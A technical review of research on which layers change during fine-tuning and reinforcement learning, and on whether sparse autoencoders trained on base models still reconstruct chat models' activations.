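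### Equal steps in every layer

Late layers may change more simply because they receive a stronger error signal during training. The signal starts at the output and can weaken as it travels backwards through the network. Billa tested this explanation with 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models, including two that are not transformers, with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

Billa passed 290 inputs through each model before and after training, measured the Procrustes distance between the two sets of activations at seven depths, and fitted a straight line to the distances. A slope of 0.5 means the distance grows by about 0.5 from the bottom of the network to the top, on a scale that ends at 1.41. The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 standard runs and −0.03 in the other. Some runs favoured change in the late layers by design, giving lower layers smaller learning rates or freezing the bottom half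 of the network, but the pattern also held when every layer had the same learning rate.

For the equal-step control, Billa rescaled each layer's update after every training step:

$$\Delta W_l \;\leftarrow\; \tau\,\frac{\|W_l\|}{\|\Delta W_l\|}\,\Delta W_l, \qquad \tau = 0.001.$$

The update keeps its direction, but its size becomes a fixed fraction of the layer's weights. A layer whose weights have a norm of 50 moves by 0.05 at each step, however strong or weak its error signal. If the late layers changed more only because they took larger steps, the slope should disappear. With ordinary next-token training, the results for small models were mixed:

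| Model | Parameters | Standard slope | Equal-step slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| OPT | 125 million | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| CodeGen | 350 million | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 0.131 | 0.000 |

In GPT-2 and OPT, each layer's MLP receives the residual stream after attention has added its output, while in CodeGen and Pythia, attention and the MLP receive the same input. This difference seemed to explain the results for small models, but the explanation failed for larger ones. The equal-step slope was 0.265 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.099 in OPT-1.3B.

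A positive equal-step slope is also weaker evidence that late layers are special than it seems. The control makes each step in the weights the same size across layers, but the effects of those steps still accumulate in the residual stream. The total weight change can also differ between layers, because a layer whose steps keep pointing the same way changes more than one whose steps cancel out.

The control can also create problems. Some of Billa's runs used contrastive objectives, which train a model to give related inputs similar activations. In the GPT-style models, these objectives gave the early layers almost no training signal. Enlarging those layers' tiny updates to the standard size mostly amplified noise, and several slopes became negative.

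A straight line also hides how the change is distributed across layers. When change is measured with CKA and averaged over objectives, the final layer accounts for 98% of the total across the seven depths in GPT-2, but 47% in Pythia. "Late layers change most" therefore describes a broad trend in Pythia, while in GPT-2 almost all the change is in the final layer.

Slopes also tended to be steeper when the new objective pulled the model's last layer in a different direction from pretraining. This correlation was positive in eight of nine models. Billa did not test instruction tuning or RLHF. RLHF might produce a steeper slope than SFT because it departs further from next-token prediction.

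### Training one layer at a time

An equal-step run still trains the whole network. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, asked how much of the gain from reinforcement learning a model can get by training a single layer. Let $S_0$ be the model's score before reinforcement learning, $S_{\text{full}}$ its score after training every layer, and $S_l$ its score after training only layer $l$. The layer's contribution is the share of the full gain that it recovers:

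$$C_l = \frac{S_l - S_0}{S_{\text{full}} - S_0}.$$

If full training raises a score from 40 to 60 and training only one layer raises it to 56, that layer's contribution is 0.8. The contributions need not add up to 1, because training any of several layers may produce the same improvement. A value above 1 means training that layer alone raised the score more than training all the layers.

The researchers tested seven Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models on mathematics, coding and agent tasks, using GRPO and two related algorithms, GiGPO and Dr. GRPO. Training a single layer could recover most of the gain from full training, and in some cases it did better. The best layers to train were in the middle of the network, and layers near either end contributed much less. The ranking of layers was similar across tasks, algorithms and both generations of Qwen. All seven models come from one developer, though,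 so the ranking may partly reflect how Qwen models are built.

These results are hard to square with the idea that the gain has to come from the late layers. They don't show that the middle layers change most when the whole network trains, or even that they do most of the work. For small updates, the improvement in the reward $J$ is roughly

$$\Delta J \approx \sum_l g_l \cdot \Delta\theta_l,$$

where $\Delta\theta_l$ is the change in layer $l$'s weights and $g_l$ is the gradient, which measures how strongly the reward responds to them. A layer's share depends both on how far it moves and on how much each bit of movement helps.

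Suppose that in full training a late layer moves 3 units, each of which adds 1 point to the score, while a middle layer moves 1 unit, which adds 4 points. The late layer changes three times as much, but the middle layer contributes 4 of the 7 points. Trained alone, the middle layer could produce all 7 points by moving 1.75 units. Comparing the models before and after full training would therefore identify the late layer as the important one, even though training single layers would identify the middle one.

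Zhao and colleagues' SFT results fit this pattern. The late layers changed most, but training the middle block worked best. This may be because a middle layer can use the features that earlier layers have built, and many later layers can use what it adds.

In at least one model, reinforcement learning also changed the middle layers' activations most. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes GRPO training on a turn-based game with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers. The largest reorganization was around layer 12, while early and late layers stayed comparatively stable. Before training, the activations at layer 12 fell into clear groups by turn, with an F statistic, which compares variation between turns with variation within them, of 5,285. After training, F was 316 and the layer instead tracked progress through the game. The grouping by turn reappeared later in the network, with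 an F of 5,379 at layer 18. Reinforcement learning seems to have altered middle-layer representations on this task, but a single small model is limited evidence.

Pretraining may determine which layers matter for a task. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, removed layers from base models and from versions post-trained with instruction tuning, distillation or reinforcement learning. The layers most important for mathematics were the same before and after post-training. That would help explain why Zhang, Hu and colleagues' rankings were so stable, but a layer that a task depends on is not necessarily a good one to train.

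### Freezing part of the network

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and divided the layers into early, middle and late thirds. Starting from a model that had already gone through SFT, they applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards while freezing one third at a time. They concluded that freezing the late third eliminates the gains. Their scores, in percent, make a much weaker case:

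| Test | Before RL | Full RL | Early frozen | Middle frozen | Late frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only mathematics | 26 | 34 | 36 | 38 | 34 |
| Correct from both image and description | 21 | 29 | 31 | 29 | 27 |
| Correct only with the image | 34 | 33 | 35 | 25 | 30 |
| MathVista | 46.5 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 46.5 | 47.9 |
| MathVision | 18.4 | 14.1 | 21.0 | 15.5 | 16.8 |
| MathVerse | 37.0 | 37.8 | 34.5 | 35.7 | 35.0 |

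With the late layers frozen, the model kept the whole 8-point gain in text-only mathematics. It also kept 6 points of the 8-point gain on questions it had to answer correctly both from an image and from a written description of the image, and most of the small gain on MathVista. On MathVerse it fell below its starting score, but it fell further with the early layers frozen instead. Freezing the middle layers gave the best result in text-only mathematics.

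These differences may also be noisy. The first three tests have only whole-number scores, which suggests about 100 questions each. If so, a score of 34% has a standard error of nearly 5 points, and a 2-point difference between two versions could easily be due to chance.

The freezing results are consistent with the single-layer results. If training one middle layer can produce most of the improvement, then training with the late third frozen should too, because that middle layer can still change. In Li, Li and Zhou's text-only test, it produced the full improvement.

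Their other measurements show that which layers matter depends on what is measured. When they skipped single layers of the base model, skipping late layers hurt mathematics most. But both SFT and reinforcement learning changed the weights most in the middle third of the layers. Their formula for an update subtracts the base model's weights, so the reinforcement-learning figures may also include changes from the earlier SFT.

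Robotics offers a better example of late layers being good places to train. In *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer*, Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied $\pi_{0.5}$, a robot-control model with two 18-layer stacks. One stack processes camera images and instructions, and the other, called the action expert, produces movements. On five simulated tasks, training only one action-expert layer, about four-fifths of the way up, gave results comparable to training every layer in both stacks. Several neighbouring layers did almost as well.

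The choice of layer mattered less in the action expert than in the image-and-language stack. On one task, training a single layer gave a final success rate between 88% and 95% in the action expert, depending on the layer, and between 49% and 93% in the image-and-language stack. On a real robot, single-layer and full training both succeeded in all 30 trials on each of three tasks, so one layer was enough, but these trials can't show whether either method is better.

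The task, the model and the training method all differ from those in the Qwen experiments, and any of them could explain why the best layers were later. The model seems the most likely reason, because an action expert is a separate network that draws on another stack of layers, so its late layers are not equivalent to those of a text model.

The task seems to matter less, since the ranking of layers in Qwen barely depended on whether the model was learning mathematics, coding or agent tasks. The training method may also matter. Jia and colleagues trained two helper networks to improve and select the robot's actions, and the main model learned by imitating the resulting actions, which is closer to SFT on a changing dataset than to GRPO.

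They also observed that after they trained a single action-expert layer, later layers attended more to action tokens and less to language tokens, even though the weights of those later layers had not changed.

### How reinforcement learning changes the weights

Training a single layer is an artificial restriction. When reinforcement learning is free to change every weight, it changes surprisingly few of them. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after this stage. They covered seven algorithms, among them DPO, GRPO and PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm for RLHF). They counted a weight as changed if it had moved by more than 0.00001:

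| Training | Model | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tulu 3 8B | 18.6% |
| DPO | Tulu 3 70B | 4.8% |
| PPO, mathematics | Mistral 7B | 19.2% |
| GRPO, mathematics | DeepSeekMath 7B | 31.5% |
| GRPO, from a base model | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 14.0% |

The researchers summarize the range as 5–30%. SFT, by contrast, changed 85–94% of the weights.

Some weights count as "unchanged" here only because they changed too little to register. The checkpoints store weights in bfloat16, a compact number format. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding erases any change smaller than about 0.00003. The same rounding applied to the SFT checkpoints, so the contrast between the two kinds of training is real, but it may reflect the size of the updates more than the number of weights updated. That explanation fits the tiny weight change that Runwal and colleagues measured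 in Granite.

In the DPO model and in one trained with PRIME, an algorithm that also rewards intermediate steps, every layer had a similar share of changed weights. The exception was the normalization parameters, which hardly changed in any layer. This is evidence against a simple version of the late-layer view, in which RLHF leaves the middle layers' weights untouched. But the share of changed weights doesn't measure how much they changed. Two layers could each have 20% of their weights changed, with changes ten times larger in one than in the other.

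The most likely reason for the small updates is that the model trains on responses close to those it would already write. In next-token training, the size of the gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to $1 - \pi(y)$, where $\pi(y)$ is the probability the model already gives that token. A token with a probability of 0.01 therefore gets a gradient about ten times as large as one with a probability of 0.9. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own successful answers changed only about 9% of the weights, while DPO on unfamiliar responses changed more than 90%. GRPO changed about 30% of the weights with a penalty for moving away from the reference model and 31% without it, so the penalty made little difference. Preference tuning therefore doesn't always change few weights, and DPO could alter much more of the network in one chat model than in another.

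The researchers then repeated the DPO and PRIME runs, updating only the weights that had changed in the original runs. Average scores were slightly higher than with full training, at 41.9 against 40.3 for DPO and 72.2 against 69.8 for PRIME. The set of changed weights was also partly repeatable. Two runs that differed only in random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance.

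Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that reproducing a fully trained model's behaviour requires changing every layer, but in the single-layer experiments, changing one layer was often enough to match its benchmark score. Both can be true, because two models can get the same score while differing in their weights and in much of what they write.

### Strong and weak directions in a preference update

Counting changed weights treats them all alike, but a few patterns of change may account for most of the effect. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, looked for such patterns in DPO and GRPO updates. They trained with LoRA, so the update to each weight matrix was a sum of at most 64 components:

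$$\Delta W = \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{16} \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top}_{\text{head}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=17}^{64} \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top}_{\text{tail}}.$$

Each component responds to one input direction, $v_i$, and writes along one output direction, $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. The components are ordered from strongest to weakest. The researchers call the first 16 the head and the rest the tail.

Across 12 combinations of model, algorithm and data, training produced a few leading components without eliminating the weaker ones. The concentration was mild in the most closely tracked run, on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Its effective rank, out of a possible 64, fell from 43.6 to 41.5 early in training and ended at 42.0.

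To see what the head and tail of an update each do, the researchers trained two DPO updates from the same base model, one on tasks that reward quick, shallow answers and the other on tasks that need several steps of reasoning. They then loaded the head or the tail of each update alone. The model behaved much like the base model with only the tail, but its behaviour clearly changed with only the head. With the head of the quick-answer update, it did poorly on unfamiliar tasks. With the head of the reasoning update, it did better on them than with the complete update.

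Mixing the two updates gave a similar result. A model with the head of one update and the tail of the other behaved more like the run that supplied the head. This isn't surprising, because the head is defined as the strongest components. Scaling the tail up to the head's size before loading it would test more fairly whether the two parts do different things.

The tail still seems to matter during training. When the researchers removed it after every step, the model learned something but fell well short of full training, especially on unfamiliar tasks. When they kept only the tail, the model stayed close to the base model. Removing the tail may limit learning because a useful component can start out weak and be deleted before it grows.

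Each matrix has its own head, a small set of directions within that matrix. The researchers split the attention and MLP matrices in every layer and loaded all the heads together, so their results don't show whether the late layers' heads accounted for most of the effect. Loading the heads from the middle and late layers separately would test that. The method also needs checking on full fine-tuning, where Mukherjee and colleagues found that updates used more than 99% of the available directions. A small head could still dominate those updates, because even very weak directions count toward that figure.

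### Preference rewards and the readout

None of the single-layer experiments above used DPO or rewards based on human preferences. Even the two DPO updates that Zhang, Jin and colleagues analysed came from tasks with checkable answers. This gap matters because the two kinds of reward may favour different layers. Solving a mathematics problem probably depends on the middle layers, but a model might please a human rater partly by changing the tone or length of its answers, which late layers may be able to do alone.

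The closest test is in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, where Akiyoshi Tomihari trained Pythia-2.8B with SFT and then with GRPO, using rewards from ArmoRM, an existing reward model that scores general responses. The readout matrix moved towards its final values faster than any other part of the network. This measures how early each part changed relative to its own total change, so it doesn't show which part changed most.

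Tomihari first trained only the readout, which improved reward little. Training the whole model then raised reward substantially, with the largest increase in the first pass through the data. This suggests that RLHF does not mainly alter how a model words its answers, because if it did, training the readout alone might have captured much of the gain.

The mathematics suggests why the readout is so limited. Suppose the model produces token $v$ when its final vector is $\phi$, and the response earns a reward $\hat r$. One training step on the readout changes the token scores for another final vector, $\phi'$, by

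$$\Delta\,\text{scores}(\phi') = \eta\,\hat r\,(\phi \cdot \phi')\,(e_v - \pi),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\pi$ is the vector of token probabilities at $\phi$, and $e_v$ is 1 for token $v$ and 0 for every other token. If $\phi \cdot \phi'$ is positive, rewarding a token in one context also raises its score in the other. In Pythia-2.8B, the final vectors from different samples had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 and a minimum of 0.25. The readout can therefore easily make a token more likely everywhere, but it struggles to learn when to use it.

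Tomihari's experiment shows that learning a preference-like reward takes more than a new readout, because the layers below have to supply vectors that distinguish one context from another. All 32 of those layers were trained together, so the experiment doesn't show whether the late layers matter more than the middle ones.

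## Using a base model's sparse autoencoder on the chat model

Similarity scores and weight changes measure how much a network changed overall, but they don't show whether particular features survived post-training. To check this, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the base model, then test whether its dictionary of features also reconstructs the chat model's activations accurately. If it does, the chat model probably still uses most of the old features.

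Another reason to run this test is that training new SAEs can take a lot of compute. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public set of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Training them took over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, and few groups could repeat that for every chat model.

### The splicing test

The distance between an activation and its reconstruction shows how large the SAE's error is, but not whether the error matters to the model. The splicing test measures both:

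1. Run the chat model on some text up to the chosen layer and record the residual stream $x$ at each token.
2. Pass $x$ through the base model's SAE to get a reconstruction, $\hat x$.
3. Put $\hat x$ in place of $x$ and run the remaining layers as usual.
4. Compare the next-token loss with that of the untouched chat model.

The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.70 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-1.70}$, or 18%.

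Researchers usually report three other numbers. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. An SAE can nearly always reduce its error by using more features, so a fair comparison needs SAEs with similar L0. Explained variance measures the reconstruction itself:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \|x_i - \hat x_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|x_i - \bar x\|^2},$$

where $\bar x$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. An SAE that does no better than guessing the average every time scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score. Loss recovered compares the damage from splicing with the damage from setting the activation to zero:

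$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{untouched}}}.$$

A poor score for the base SAE could mean that post-training changed the features, or only that SAEs are imperfect. The test therefore needs a second SAE, trained in the same way on the chat model, as a reference.

### The first results

Kissane, Krzyzanowski, Conmy and Nanda ran the original study in 2024, and Lieberum and colleagues later extended it. The original study covered three pairs of base and chat models. For each pair, the researchers trained one SAE on each model at a middle layer, using the Pile, a large public mixture of web pages, books, papers and code. The Mistral SAEs had about 131,000 features each and trained on 800 million tokens.

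In Mistral-7B-Instruct, they spliced at layer 16 of 32. The untouched model had a loss of 1.70 on Pile text. The loss was 1.78 with the chat SAE, 1.80 with the base SAE and 10.37 with the activation set to zero. The base SAE therefore recovered

$$\frac{10.37 - 1.80}{10.37 - 1.70} = \frac{8.57}{8.67} \approx 98.8\%$$

of the loss, against about 99% for the chat SAE.

These percentages are flattering because they compare the autoencoder's reconstruction with zeroing the activation, which destroys the model. Mistral's layers have no bias terms, so a residual stream of zeros stays at zero all the way to the readout, which then gives each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary the same score. The resulting loss is $\ln 32{,}000$, or 10.37, which is the figure Kissane and colleagues measured. Against that baseline, a reconstruction that raised the loss from 1.70 to 2.57 would recover 90% of the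 loss, even though it would cut the typical probability of the right token by more than half. Kissane and colleagues call the zero baseline very unrealistic.

The rise in loss and the explained variance are more informative:

| Chat model | SAE trained on | L0 | Rise in loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | chat model | 101 | 0.08 | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | base model | 126 | 0.10 | 60.9% |
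| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | chat model | 27 | 0.43 | 76.1% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | base model | 18 | 0.24 | 59.2% |
| Gemma v1 2B chat | chat model | 60 | 0.06 | 79.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B chat | base model | 219 | 6.99 | −1,499% |

On the chat model, Mistral's base SAE did almost as little damage as its chat SAE, but it explained 8 percentage points less of the variance and used a quarter more features.

That gap leaves room for a real change. Suppose the base SAE describes everything the chat model inherited as well as before, and misses whatever post-training added. If the added part is unrelated to the rest and makes up a share $s$ of the chat model's variance, the unexplained share $U$ becomes

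$$U_{\text{chat}} = (1 - s)\,U_{\text{base}} + s.$$

This SAE left 31.9% of the variance unexplained on the base model and 39.1% on the chat model. Solving for $s$ gives 0.106, so about a tenth of the chat model's variance could lie along directions that the base dictionary lacks entirely. Alternatively, many old features could each fit slightly worse, and the average alone can't show which is the case.

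With Qwen, the base SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations much worse than the chat SAE did, yet it raised the loss less. A likely reason is that chat training had made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its loss on the Pile was 2.99, compared with 2.29 for the base model. By dropping part of what chat training added, the base SAE may move the activations back towards the base model's, which would improve predictions on web text.

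Splicing the base SAE into Qwen's chat model reduced its loss on users' prompts from 4.20 to 3.69. Lieberum and colleagues also found that base SAEs sometimes reduced the loss on prompts to the Gemma 2 chat model. They point out that post-training rewards a model only for its responses, so it can get worse at predicting what users write. An SAE that discards what is specific to the chat model can therefore raise the loss only slightly, or even lower it. Comparing the spliced model's predictions with those of the original chat model, instead of with the text, would avoid this problem.

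Kissane and colleagues also tried the reverse transfer, from chat to base. It worked less well in Mistral, where the chat SAE raised the base model's loss by 0.28, compared with 0.12 for the base model's own SAE. This could mean that post-training removed features, but the chat SAE also activated fewer features per token (72, against 95 for the base SAE), which alone would make its reconstruction worse. Qwen showed almost no gap in loss (0.38 against 0.36).

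All three tests used middle layers: layer 16 of 32 in Mistral, 13 of 24 in Qwen and 9 of 18 in Gemma. The Mistral and Qwen results support the part of the claim about middle-layer features. The study tested no late layers, so it cannot show that they change more.

Transfer of a base model's sparse autoencoder to the chat model also provides little evidence about RLHF on its own. The best-known result concerns SFT, because the early Mistral chat models had no preference tuning. The Qwen1.5 and Gemma chat models had both, and transfer worked in Qwen but failed in Gemma, so preference training does not always prevent transfer.

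### Where transfer fails

The figures above leave out a few tokens with very large activations. Kissane and colleagues scaled Mistral's activations to an average length of 64 and excluded any longer than 200. In the chat model, only 0.22% of tokens exceeded this limit, and nearly all were newlines or the special token that marks the start of a text.

The base SAE reconstructs these tokens extremely badly. Including them raised the mean squared error from about 1,300 to 724,000 and lowered explained variance from 60.9% to 32.2%. The increase in loss grew less, from 0.10 to 0.14, but the effect spreads to later tokens because they attend to these positions. The chat SAE did not have this reconstruction problem, so an SAE can learn these activations if it is trained on the right model.

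Excluding 0.22% of tokens is reasonable for testing whether ordinary features survive. It is harder to justify for a monitor that has to process whole conversations, each with a start token and many newlines.

In Gemma v1 2B, transfer failed on ordinary tokens too. The explained variance was −1,499%, meaning that the squared error was 16 times what guessing the average activation would give. Using the chat model's SAE on the base model was even worse, with nearly 7,000 features active per token and a loss of 98. The same SAE worked well on the chat model, raising the loss by only 0.06, so the chat model's activations are not unusually hard to reconstruct.

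Kissane and colleagues suggest that the failure occurs because Gemma's base and chat weights differ far more than those of other pairs, as Tom Lieberum had noticed. They do not know why the weights differ so much. The failure shows that a large dictionary cannot fit just any activation, so the good result on Mistral is evidence that its base and chat models share most of their directions.

### Models fine-tuned for mathematics and code

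A follow-up project looked for a way to predict failure in advance. It applied base SAEs to a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems with worked solutions, and to a Gemma v1 2B model fine-tuned on Python code. The SAEs came from layer 8 of 32 in Mistral and layer 6 of 18 in Gemma. Before splicing anything, the project measured the cosine similarity between each base model's activations and those of its fine-tuned version:

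| | Mistral, mathematics | Gemma, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to base model | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| L0, base → fine-tuned | 83 → 90 | 54 → 85 |
| Rise in loss, base → fine-tuned | 0.15 → 0.16 | 0.51 → 4.21 |
| Explained variance, base → fine-tuned | 68% → 58% | 97% → −1,027% |
| Features that never activate, base → fine-tuned | 0.8% → 0.6% | 48% → 0.1% |

The cosine similarity correctly predicted the result in both cases. It takes minutes to compute and needs no SAE, although two models are too few to set a threshold. The last row shows another warning sign that takes little compute to check. Nearly half of the Gemma SAE's features did not activate on the base model, but almost all of those did on the fine-tuned one. SAE training had left these directions unused, and the fine-tuned model's activations had moved far enough to trigger them.

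The Python model started from Gemma's chat version, which the base SAE already failed to describe. Much of the SAE's failure on the Python model therefore probably came from changes made before the code training, so the Gemma result doesn't show that training on code makes SAEs fail. The Mistral result doesn't measure transfer on mathematics problems, where fine-tuning had presumably changed the model most, because the project tested both models on the kind of text their SAEs had trained on.

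After Mistral was fine-tuned on mathematics, the base SAE's explained variance fell by 10 points, slightly more than the 8-point gap between the chat and base SAEs on the general chat model. The loss hardly changed in either case. An SAE can evidently fail to reconstruct a noticeable part of the activation and still keep most of what matters for predicting ordinary text. Explained variance and loss don't measure whether the SAE's features still activate on the same tokens.

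### Conversations are harder than web pages

Kissane and colleagues also tested the SAEs on the chat model's own replies, which are closer to its normal use than text from the Pile. They had Mistral-7B-Instruct answer about 50 instructions from the Alpaca dataset, then spliced in each SAE on the response tokens only. Without an SAE, the model's loss was just 0.16, because it was predicting its own most likely words. The loss rose to 0.46 with the chat SAE and 0.49 with the base SAE.

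On conversations, the base SAE was again nearly as good as the chat SAE, but both damaged the model's predictions about three times as much as on web text. The typical probability of the right token fell from 85% to 63% with the chat SAE and 61% with the base SAE. Explained variance was also low, at 54.4% and 49.7% respectively. Both SAEs were trained only on the Pile, so much of the problem seems to come from their training text.

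Lieberum and colleagues ran a larger version of this test on Gemma 2 9B, whose chat version had gone through both SFT and RLHF. They trained SAEs on the chat version at layers 9, 20 and 31 of 42, using ordinary documents wrapped in the markers that normally surround a user's message and the model's reply. Then they sampled 1,024 responses to prompts from the SFT data of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an older Google model, and reconstructed the activations with both these SAEs and the base model's.

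The base SAEs raised the loss almost as little as the chat SAEs did. The gap in explained variance was wider, as in Mistral. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mainly "re-weights" features from the base model and also adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. A base SAE could describe the re-weighted features but would miss the new ones, which would hurt explained variance more than loss.

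This interpretation is sensible, but the researchers offer it as speculation. They ruled out the simpler explanation that the chat model's activations differ only in overall size. Rescaling them to match the base model's average size made the trade-off between L0 and explained variance very slightly worse.

If their hypothesis is right, the features that a base SAE misses could be unimportant for next-token loss but still important for safety. A feature that marks a request as dangerous might be active on very few tokens and change only the first words of a reply. Missing it would barely change the average loss over thousands of tokens.

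### Adapting an SAE cheaply

Kissane and colleagues found that a base SAE doesn't need much extra training to fit the chat model. They continued training the Mistral base SAE on the chat model's activations for 5 million tokens of Pile text, about 0.6% of the 800 million that a new SAE had needed. This time they kept the tokens with very large activations:

| SAE used on Mistral-7B-Instruct | L0 | Rise in loss | Explained variance |
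|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on chat model from scratch | 101 | 0.08 | 69.4% |
| Base SAE, unchanged | 170 | 0.14 | 32.2% |
| Base SAE, adapted | 86 | 0.11 | 65.4% |

The adapted SAE explained nearly as much variance as one trained from scratch, while using fewer features. Adapting Qwen's base SAE took only 2.5 million tokens and raised its explained variance from −160% to 74.2%, compared with 76.2% for an SAE trained from scratch. The researchers did not try to adapt the Gemma v1 SAE, so it is unclear whether a short training run can repair an SAE that fails completely on the chat model.

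Most of the improvement from adapting the SAE in Mistral came from the outlier tokens. On ordinary tokens, the unchanged base SAE explained 60.9% of the variance. The adapted SAE explained 65.4% with outliers included, so the improvement on ordinary features was probably only a few points. This fits the view that the base and chat models have similar middle layers.

Adapting an SAE can also make its feature labels less accurate. Researchers often label features by reading the text that activates them, and further training moves the feature directions. A feature labelled "French text" on the base model may respond to something slightly different after training on 5 million more tokens. Kissane and colleagues measured reconstruction and sparsity but did not check whether the adapted features were still easy to interpret.

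### Training on whole conversations

Both reference SAEs in the Mistral study were trained on Pile text, which leaves open how good a chat SAE trained on conversations could be. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this on seven Llama and Qwen2.5 chat models in *Breaking the Block*. SAE training usually joins unrelated documents and cuts the result into blocks of, for example, 2,048 tokens. A token near the start of one document can then attend to the end of another, so its activation reflects unrelated text. Their alternative, FAST (Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training), runs each conversation through the model separately and includes the chat markers.

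They compared three SAEs, all trained on the chat model. One learned from blocks of Pile text, another from conversations joined into blocks, and the third from separate conversations. This design makes it possible to tell how much of the improvement comes from the text and how much from keeping conversations apart. The paper reports errors as base-2 logarithms, and converting them back gives the following mean squared errors:

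| Test | Pile in blocks | Conversations in blocks | FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special tokens, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, layer 18 | 36.7 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| All tokens, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, layer 20 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

On special tokens, such as the markers that open each turn, switching the training data from the Pile to conversations cut the error by a factor of 13. Keeping conversations separate cut the remaining error by another 45%. Across all tokens, separation made almost no difference in this Llama model. The advantage of FAST is therefore largest on special tokens, where SAEs trained on web text do worst.

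FAST conversations could run to 8,192 tokens, so the researchers repeated the test in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a limit of 2,048 for both methods. They measured the KL divergence (how far apart two probability distributions are) between the spliced and untouched models' predictions. The divergence was about a third as large with FAST as with joined conversations, so longer context does not explain the result. This measure also avoids the problem with next-token loss that appeared in Qwen.

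FAST features also seemed easier to interpret. GPT-4o rated features on a five-point scale by the consistency of the text that activated them. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 21.1% of FAST features scored 4 or 5, compared with 10.2% for training on joined conversations and 7.0% for training on the Pile. Almost four-fifths of FAST features still scored 3 or lower.

The reconstructions are surprisingly good for SAEs trained on only 41 million tokens. FAST changed the loss by between −0.51% and 0.37%, while the other methods raised it by as much as 41% and 51% in some settings. Errors this small may mean that the SAEs keep many features active, so they should be judged on L0 as well.

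The study is relevant to the chat SAEs that transfer tests use as a reference. It did not test transfer itself, because none of its three SAEs came from a base model. A chat SAE trained on Pile text can perform poorly on conversations, so a base SAE that matches it there may also be poor. The 0.03 gap in loss that Kissane and colleagues found on Mistral's responses might be wider against a chat SAE trained on conversations.

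### What the public SAEs cover

Most researchers use SAEs that somebody else has trained, and most of the large public sets come from base models:

| Models | Type | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | base | all |
| Gemma 2, 27B | base | three |
| Gemma 2, 9B | chat | three |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | base | all |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, six models | base | all |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | chat | all |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and 4B | chat | all |
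| Qwen3, 8B | chat | first nine |

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes the Llama set of 256 SAEs, each with about 32,000 or 128,000 features. All were trained on the base model, so using them on Llama's chat version depends on their features transferring to it.

*Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest set of SAEs for Qwen models. According to the model card for one of them, *SAE Res Qwen3.5 9B Base W64K L0 50*, using base-model SAEs on post-trained checkpoints is reasonable in most situations. This advice is not a measured result, but the Qwen team also used such SAEs during post-training, with some success.

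In one experiment, the team wanted to stop models from switching into the wrong language. They picked out features for Chinese, Russian and Korean, then added a penalty to SFT whenever those features were unusually active in text that should have been in another language. On the larger of two datasets, Qwen3-1.7B switched into Chinese in 0.81% of responses after ordinary SFT and 0.22% after SFT with the penalty. Qwen3-8B improved less, from 0.96% to 0.66%.

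In another experiment, adding the direction of a "repetition" feature to the residual stream of models that had already been through SFT made them repeat themselves. Reinforcement learning then used these repetitive responses as examples of what to avoid. The resulting models fell into endless repetition much less often than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

These experiments suggest that some base-model directions keep their effects through SFT, but they are a less demanding test than splicing. Steering only adds a direction to the activation, and at high enough strength it may work even if the encoder no longer measures that feature correctly. A monitor, however, depends on the encoder's measurements. *Qwen-Scope* also describes removing activations of extreme size, most often those at the first token, before training its SAEs, so these SAEs may have trouble with the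 same tokens that caused problems in Mistral.

SAEs trained directly on a chat model don't have to transfer from the base model, but their training text may still be unlike chat conversations. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen3 chat models using educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu. Their SAEs for the 8-billion-parameter model go no further than the ninth of 36 layers, so a study of its middle layers would have to use the base model's SAEs or train new ones.

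Their results also show why one metric is not enough to evaluate an SAE. When they allowed 160 active features instead of 80, explained variance hardly changed, but the spliced model's loss generally improved. Two SAEs can have nearly the same reconstruction error but differ in how well they preserve the information later layers use.

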